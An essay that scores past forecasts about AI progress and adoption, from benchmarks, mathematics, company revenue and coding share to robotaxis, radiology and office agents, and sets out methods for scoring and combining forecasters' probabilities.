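On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, Todd expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three of his five forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and in the other two he expected much slower progress than occurred.

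Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. This was a sensible hedge, and it would have worked if progress had slowed. His second reason is more like the error of linear thinking that Kurzweil describes. Although Todd expected AI soon, he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

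Todd's comparison of revenue forecasts needs more care. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and he counts $100 billion by July. But in October 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI included the full value of sales through partners. OpenAI's own method gives about $50 billion.

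If the July total was too high by the same $20 billion, the real figure was $80 billion, still below the superforecasters' $90 billion. The total passed their number soon afterwards. Todd puts Anthropic's September revenue at about $65 billion, which makes $115 billion with the corrected figure for OpenAI. Anthropic counts partners' sales in full, but switching to OpenAI's method would have to cut its revenue by nearly 40% to bring the total down to $90 billion. So the superforecasters seem to have been too low, though by less than the uncorrected figures suggested. The correction counts more heavily against Todd's own prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which is almost twice the corrected September total.

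### How long mathematics would hold out

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, it asked several leading mathematicians to review some of the hardest problems. Terence Tao expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers thought getting even one right was well beyond the AI of the day. The best score on the whole benchmark was then about 2%, and it passed 90% within two years.

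Gowers was describing what AI could do in 2024, and the low scores largely bore him out. Tao's remark was a forecast, and AI improved faster than he expected. In the mathematicians' defence, they had seen only the hardest problems, while the score of 94% covers easier ones as well. But in July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a still harder set, on which the best model started at about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The mathematicians were excellent judges of how hard the problems were, but they had no comparable experience of how quickly AI would learn to solve them.

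AI researchers had that experience but forecast no better. According to Todd, in December 2024 more than 1,000 of them gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came less than two years after that forecast.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16. Todd's forecast, which gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, was further off and scores 0.86. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Todd's deadline was 13 years earlier, which made a low probability much easier to defend.

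He says he had expected a gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many sceptics reasonably expected the same, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small.

### Kokotajlo and Marcus

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, has the best-known record among the optimists. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story. He foresaw models that reason in written steps, developers spending more computing power on each answer, broad US controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. He dated some advances too late. His story has AI playing the negotiation game *Diplomacy* as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players online in 2022. He also expected the internet to split into separate ideological territories,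 each with its own AI censorship and propaganda, which hasn't happened in anything like the form he described.

The essay is impressive, but people remember it because so much of it came true. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, so somebody was likely to do well. His next forecast is a fairer test because he was already famous, and readers were going to check it however it turned out.

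That attempt was *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with several co-authors in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its numerical predictions had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of its other predictions were on schedule. Todd cites a range of 70–90% from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

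These are self-assessments and involved some judgement. In the first grading, averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse measure and averaged over groups of related predictions, which gave a lower score. Kurzweil never chose a less flattering measure when he graded himself.

A pace of 65% stretches the scenario's timetable by about half. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Measured from April 2025, that period would instead run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly later on, which would push the dates back, before accounting for any speedup from AI's own research. Grading the early predictions can't show whether the scenario's ending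 is right, because they mostly extend known trends, while the jump to superintelligence depends on AI research speeding itself up.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was the most prominent sceptic in these years. In March 2024 he predicted that there would be no massive advance that year and no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. He was right about hallucinations, and he looked right about the advance until 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3 and the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose twelvefold.

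Marcus's worst forecast was about mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw how far AI would get, and Todd reports that when Schmidt said so in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus's short-term doubts about reliability have been much more accurate than his doubts about what models could achieve.

He has also bet on his views. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, among them writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. The bet is still open. At those odds, it was worth taking for Marcus unless he thought AI had more than a 91% chance of doing at least eight, so his acceptance is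 very weak evidence of how sceptical he is. The odds do suggest that Brundage was very confident, or was happy to risk a donation to make a point.

### Company leaders' dates

Some public predictions by leaders of AI companies have not come true on time. In 2020 Elon Musk said AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and he later predicted it would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the later prediction as missed. Of the five predictions it had settled as of September 2026, only one was a hit, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

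The website's figure of one in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is partly because the website logs the most attention-grabbing predictions and has settled only a handful. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a complete miss, while Todd considers how late it was. He says that someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

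The website also treats cautious statements as firm ones. One of the misses it lists is from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. "May" gives no probability, so nobody can say how wrong he was. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, a forecast that no outcome would have contradicted.

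Musk, by contrast, gave a deadline, and it has passed. Today's models prove famous theorems but are still worse than many people at open-ended work. Extending his timetable as Todd suggests might make his forecast correct, but nobody will know until AI is smarter than any human.

### The panel of June 2026

The experts' forecasts for broader milestones have moved much less than the benchmark scores. In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could be later than when it first existed. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, and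 costs no more than five times as much as the person.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Linear interpolation between these dates puts their overall chance at 50% in about 2057.

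The two groups were much further apart in 2022. Hadshar, who analysed the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, gives median dates for advanced AI of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The definitions and participants have changed since then, so the dates aren't strictly comparable with the current ones. But the superforecasters' median has moved from 14 years after the experts' to slightly before it.

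The superforecasters also changed their minds more than the experts during the panel's first year. In 2025 and again in 2026, panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters' 2022 forecasts about AI were worse than the experts', but the habit of revising that makes them good forecasters on other subjects seems to have since brought their views on AI up to date.

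The panel's forecasts on nearer questions still look slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The experts expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

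Going from one and a half hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. If the experts meant mid-2030, they expected a doubling every 21 months, and the superforecasters one every 11 months. A 2025 METR study had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Both groups therefore expected progress to slow a lot, the experts more so than the superforecasters.

The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among the experts and 3.5 hours among the superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

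## Forecasts about AI in use, scored

Sceptics were too pessimistic about most benchmarks, but they have often done better on forecasts about products and workplaces. High test scores don't mean that a machine can run a taxi service or replace a hospital department. Four of the best-known forecasts about AI in use concern self-driving cars, radiology, office work and programming. All four came from people who were building the technology, and the deadlines for nearly everything they predicted have now passed.

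### Driverless taxis

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals working in a ride service by 2021. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a 2017 list of twenty such predictions by car and technology executives. None of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

Brooks, the roboticist who thought human-level AI might take a century, published dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give only the earliest year something could happen.

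| Brooks's forecast in 2018 | Date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo has offered something very close in San Francisco since 2024, with remote human help |
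| A major city closes an area to human drivers | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | No city had plans to |
| A robot carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No convincing demonstration |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Not before 2023, but by 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |

Brooks's clearest miss is in the second row. He admits that the service run by Waymo, Google's sister company, "looks and feels like" the one he described and came eight years early. But he doesn't count it as driverless, because remote staff advise cars that get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent requests for staff to confirm what to do. These came in faster than staff could answer, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

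This objection is reasonable, but Brooks doesn't apply it consistently. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, relaxed his definition for the 50-city forecast to allow services with remote help. He still declared that forecast correct 18 months early, since Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. If remote help is acceptable there, it should also be acceptable in the second row, which would make him at least eight years too late. A forecaster who had used Ford's 2021 as the date for a general service in one city would have been only three years too early. Brooks was much better at predicting how slowly driverless taxis would spread than when they would first work.

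The format of his forecasts also favours him. Of the 18 in his self-driving table, only one, about closing an area to human drivers, has a latest date, and he now says it is "in grave danger". The others can fail only if the event happens too early, so they would count as correct even if it never happened. He also grades himself, as Kurzweil did. He counts language models as the next big thing beyond deep learning, although he explains in the same post that they use deep networks.

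Even with these corrections, Brooks did far better than the executives. But most of their 18 failures followed from one shared belief, that the hard part of driving was nearly solved, so they aren't 18 separate pieces of evidence against optimists. Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall, especially about robots that help elderly people or deliver parcels.

### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years". His forecast was due in 2021, or in 2026 at the latest.

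Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images, which was within his expertise. His advice to stop training people also depended on how hospitals work, which was outside his expertise.

Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was clearly wrong. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so those who began in 2016 finished in about 2022, when jobs were plentiful. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025 (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). They were still in demand in November 2026 (Jones,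 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*).

Hinton's prediction is harder to score because, within his five years, he was right about some narrow tasks but not about the whole job of reading scans. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By September 2025, Mousa writes, American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most detect only one finding in one kind of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital they weren't trained on. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too quickly, but had the general direction right.

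Even perfect image reading might not have made radiologists unnecessary. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that and nothing else changed, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. But if demand for scans then rose by 56%, all 100 would be busy again. This could easily happen, since the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals switched from film to faster digital systems. (One of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so the 36% may be out of date.)

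Rules and insurance also slow AI's adoption in radiology. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that AI isn't ready to replace them on any meaningful scale. Katz and his critics agree that hospitals haven't replaced radiologists but disagree about whether the technology could do it.

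Hospitals sometimes adopt technology faster than its performance justifies. American regulators approved software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra per screening to use it. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But when researchers studied clinics that had adopted it early, they found 20% more biopsies and no increase in cancers detected.

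### Agents in the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of just answering a question. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said more specifically that ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms that year.

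A year later, Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that "none of that ended up happening". He describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quotes Karpathy, who expected agents to take about a decade, complaining of "overpredictions" in the industry.

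Newport is right about Weil's examples, at least as a description of what people could rely on in 2025. But his "none" is too strong for Altman's forecast. Newport himself says coding agents had become impressively good at multi-step programming problems, and programming is work. Altman mentioned only the first agents, so his forecast would be correct if a few software companies produced noticeably more because of them. Someone who expected agents for programmers in 2025 but not for most other office workers would have done better than either man.

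Newport also quotes Gary Marcus as saying that language models would never deliver what companies had promised for agents. The models' failure to do so in 2025 is only weak evidence that they never will.

### Who writes the code

Dario Amodei's forecast had clearer dates. At a CFR event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

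He didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assumed he meant Anthropic's, the reading most favourable to him. About seven months after the forecast, it put the share nearer 50%, counting lines that engineers had merged into shared code. A few teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share might also have been close to 90% if it included short scripts that people run once, but few people would count those.

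Amodei had meanwhile said that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before qualifying this to "many teams". This troubled Redwood Research more than the miss did. If his range meant about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, his Brier score is 0.42. The sceptic, a Redwood writer who had expected a miss, did better than Amodei, but not by much. The writer estimates a gain of slightly more than one bit, which means giving the actual outcome a little over twice the probability that Amodei did.

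The sceptic wasn't right for long. In late January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. If Cherny was counting roughly what Redwood had counted, Anthropic passed 90% seven to eleven months after the forecast, rather than the predicted three to six, and came close to "essentially all" within the twelve months Amodei had suggested.

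If Amodei meant everyone's code, his forecast was much further off. In autumn 2025, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave Amodei an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote only 20–25% of the code that reached production. The surveys measured different things, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the share was far below 90%.

Redwood Research guesses that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Its writer expected full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company only in about 2032, which is late by Amodei's standards but very early by those of most AI researchers.

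### Why use lags behind test scores

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer two explanations for results like these. The first is that AI's effects on society are limited more by how slowly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find quicker ways to test drugs. The second is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

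Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they are sceptical about the speed of its effects and not necessarily about AI timelines. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the Internet, which transformed society without being anything like a superintelligence. After the release of GPT-5 disappointed some people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had come to agree with them because of it might have misunderstood their view, which had never relied on the models being bad.

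The first explanation fits radiology fairly well, because insurers and payment rules would hold AI back even if it read every scan perfectly. The second fits the agents of 2025. Anyone with a subscription could ask ChatGPT Agent to use a property website, but it wasn't good enough to succeed. Both explanations fit programming, because a programmer can run the code to check it and a software company can adopt a new tool within days.

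Driverless taxis are harder to classify. Kapoor and colleagues use them as an example of resistance to a technology that is already safer than human drivers. Brooks puts more weight on how often the cars need human help, which raises costs and slows their spread. Both explanations could be correct, because a car can crash less often than human drivers do and still need someone to tell it what to do when a traffic light is out.

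Some adoption has been faster than sceptics expected, so slow organisations can't explain everything. Superforecasters' estimate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue for 2026 seems to have been too low, even after the correction to OpenAI's figures. Revenue is one of the best measures of use, since customers have to think a product is worth paying for. But it doesn't show how much their work has changed, because a company can buy thousands of subscriptions long before it reorganises any department.

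### What slow adoption says about dates

An optimist can accept nearly all of this and reply that delays in adoption are weak evidence of when a capability will exist. Kapoor and colleagues' argument supports this reply. If hospitals would be slow to replace radiologists no matter how good AI became, the fact that they haven't done so is almost no evidence of how good it is.

Suppose the chance that hospitals would still employ as many radiologists in 2026 is 95% if AI can read every kind of scan and 99% if it can't. Their continued employment then favours "can't" by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. A forecaster who gave "can't" a 50% chance would raise it to 51%. People who cite radiology as proof that human-level AI is far away usually treat it as much stronger evidence than that.

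A product that fails when people try to use it is better evidence. Suppose an agent that could do ordinary office work would have a 5% chance of getting stuck on a drop-down menu for fourteen minutes, and one that couldn't do the work would have a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so a forecaster who was 50% confident that the agent wasn't ready for office work would become 91% confident after seeing it get stuck. But this is evidence about one agent in 2025, and it doesn't show how many years a better one would take.

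The distinction also affects which forecasts a sceptic can use. In the large surveys, AI researchers estimated when machines *could* do every task better and more cheaply than people, so slow adoption by hospitals shouldn't change the date. The 2026 panel's definition of AGI required a system that people could buy, but it didn't require employers to have replaced anyone. Brooks's record on driverless taxis is therefore a good reason to expect AI to spread slowly through the physical world, but a weaker reason to doubt either group's dates, particularly as his worst miss was about when the technology would first work.

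Slow adoption could still delay the capability itself if developers need real-world experience or customers' money to improve their systems. Waymo learns about dark traffic lights by driving through cities, and a firm that can't sell its robots may run out of funds before they work well. But this matters less for AI that helps build better AI, because its developers can use it immediately. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI seems to have risen from about half to nearly all in a few months, with no need for Anthropic to wait for an insurer or a regulator.

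Much of AI research beyond writing code is open-ended, and Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether agents can do that part too. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Slow adoption can't explain this result, because the agents didn't have to persuade an institution before starting work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which should give forecasters better evidence about AI timelines than another count of radiologists would.

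## How to weigh optimists against sceptics

Neither camp has been right throughout. Optimists did better on mathematics and sceptics did better on office agents, while Brooks and Marcus each did well on some kinds of question and badly on others. Anyone who needs a probability for a new question therefore has to decide how much each view is worth on that question. It is tempting to read both sides and pick the more convincing one, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that people are good at choosing between experts who disagree. A fixed procedure leaves less to taste:

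1. Restate the claim as a question with a date and a test.
2. Separate "hard", "late" and "never".
3. Find each forecaster's record on the same kind of question.
4. Score it by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Combine the views.
6. Write down what would change the weights.

### A question both sides can answer

If a sceptic says that AI will never do real research and an optimist says that it is about to, nobody can score either statement. But both could give a probability that, by the end of 2028, expert reviewers who don't know the author's identity will accept at least half of the papers that a leading AI agent writes on its own. If the sceptic thinks reviewers are too easily fooled, they should say so and propose another test before the result is known, because afterwards each side will be tempted to prefer whichever test supports it.

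Good tests are hard to find. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is vivid, but no company is likely to face that choice, so people will have to guess what a company would have done. The 2022 tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists is much easier to check, but the answer depends partly on Bostrom's opinions.

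It also matters who controls the test. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI inflated the score, but a forecaster should prefer a test controlled by people with no stake in the result.

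An argument that AI is impossible can still yield a testable prediction. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match a human mind, because it couldn't recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Armstrong and colleagues derive from his argument the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They warn against restating an opponent's claim as something broader and easier to refute.

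The sceptic should then give separate numbers for "hard", "late" and "never". They might be 95% sure that today's agents would fail the test, 80% sure that agents will still fail it at the end of 2028, and 5% sure that no AI will ever pass. An agent's failure this week supports the first number but is almost no evidence for the other two. If an agent first passes in 2029, "never" is wrong, but the 80% forecast gets a very good Brier score of 0.04.

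### Whose record, and how long?

A forecaster's track record is most useful when it covers the same kind of question. In the 2022 tournament, the experts beat the superforecasters on AI but were further off on climate technology, so a combined score would hide the experts' better results on AI. Fame is a poor substitute for a track record. Armstrong and colleagues suggest judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it or, if that isn't possible, imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury.

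Forecasts are best judged from what people wrote at the time, because people tend to misremember their forecasts as better than they were. Secondhand accounts can also stay wrong for years. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still cited the finding that experts' AI predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, ten years after Grace showed that this finding rested on a misread column.

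Graders have to choose a scoring rule before they see the results, because the choice can change the score a lot, as it did for Kurzweil. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half hits and 67% if they count as full hits.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by answering only easy questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests requiring everyone to answer every question, or using the crowd's median forecast for any question a forecaster skips. The second method can also work for pundits who never entered a contest, if a crowd was forecasting the same events.

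The Brier score works well for yes-or-no questions, but when there are several possible answers, such as a list of date ranges, it can give a better score to a forecaster who assigned the actual result a lower probability. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. A forecaster who gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss gets a better Brier score than one who gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, avoids this problem. But a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

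Luck largely determines scores on short records under any scoring rule. MacKay calculates that on evenly balanced questions, someone whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400, of beating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. He won his department's World Cup contest in 2010 by 0.002 and concludes that he probably got lucky. David Aldous simulated forecasting contests in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) and also found that 100 questions were too few to show who was more accurate in the long run.

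He also gives a test for comparing two forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by *δ* over *N* independent questions, chance variation in the gap between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most *δ*/√*N*. A gap of more than 2*δ*/√*N* is hard to attribute to chance.

The experts and superforecasters typically differed by 0.16 on the tournament's four AI outcomes. If those outcomes were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 0.08, and the actual gap of 0.24, about three times as large, would be good evidence of a real difference. But if one surge in the ability of language models decided all four outcomes, they should count as a single question. The standard deviation could then be as high as 0.15, and a gap of 0.24 could easily be luck.

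### The case for a simple average

The easiest way to combine forecasts is to weight them equally. Under the Brier score, the average of the forecasts never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and it usually scores better because some errors cancel out. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that simple averages often beat more sophisticated weighting schemes, a result researchers call the forecast combination puzzle.

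Part of the explanation is that someone has to estimate the weights. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, and their average squared errors are 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which reduce the average squared error to 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, only about 4% worse. But if someone misreads the forecasters' track records and uses 80% and 20%, the average squared error is 0.7, which is worse than with equal weights.

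This happens with real data too. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are, and they can become unstable when the process behind the data changes. Weights estimated from the slower years of AI progress could easily have this problem now. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that variation in the underlying forecasts can be much larger than the effect of changing the weights, so even a real improvement is hard to detect.

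A forecaster should average probabilities rather than dates. Suppose an optimist is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2028 and 2036, and a sceptic is 90% sure it will arrive between 2100 and 2150. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2064 to 2093, a period that both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a forecast with two humps, one early and one late, which represents the disagreement much better.

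*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows how much the method of averaging can matter. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but averaging their probabilities first and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200.

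### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke, who co-wrote that study, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

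The organisers then score the experts on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this expert by chance. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well by always giving very wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and drop anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold. They usually choose the threshold that gives the best combined forecast on the test questions.

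Ten questions are enough to catch severe overconfidence, though MacKay's calculations may make that number seem far too small. If an expert's 90% ranges were right 90% of the time, five or more of the ten true answers would fall outside them only about once in 600 attempts. Ten questions can't separate two good forecasters, but they can expose very bad ones, which Cooke's panels often contain. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies, in which the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst's.

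To test the weights on new questions, they calculated them from 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted forecasts beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis, the weighted forecasts won in 42 of 49. They also shuffled answers randomly among the members of each panel and found that chance could not explain the differences between the original experts. This suggests that skill persists from one question to the next.

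Other researchers found weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the forecast for the missing question. Weighting gave better forecasts in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later analysed 40 studies and found no significant difference either.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the check against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weights, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, which lowers the combined chance of tails to 32%. The check then scores this forecast on the removed tail.

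That objection seems right, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both favourable analyses, so independent checks would be welcome. The method also sometimes fails. In one study from San Diego, equal weights did better no matter how many test questions the researchers used to set the weights.

In Cooke and colleagues' data, averaging experts' medians produced a typical error 1.65 times that of performance-weighted probabilities and 1.46 times that of equally weighted probabilities. Equal weights therefore produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their probabilities, which doesn't require test questions.

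Forecasting contests give more support to weighting forecasters by their past scores. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), ranking forecasters by past accuracy was among the most effective ways to improve a combined forecast. Dropping bad forecasters helps a lot when there are many of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs was 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

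AI forecasters could also make Cooke's method cheaper to use. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds. A forecaster could give specialists, superforecasters and several AI programs the same test questions, such as what next year's best score on a programming benchmark will be. But the forecaster shouldn't count programs that learned from much the same text as independent opinions.

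### Updating on who is reliable

A forecaster can also treat "the experts are the better guide" and "the superforecasters are the better guide" as rival hypotheses, and use likelihood ratios to update between them. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If an event with those two probabilities happens, it favours the experts by 24.6 / 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. A forecaster who started with equal weights would then give the experts 24.6 / (24.6 + 9.7), or 72%, and the superforecasters 28%.

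Four independent events of this kind would raise the odds to about 41 to 1, the fourth power of the unrounded ratio (about 2.5). But if a single surge in AI progress produced all four outcomes, the last three add almost no evidence to the first, and the odds stay close to 2.5 to 1.

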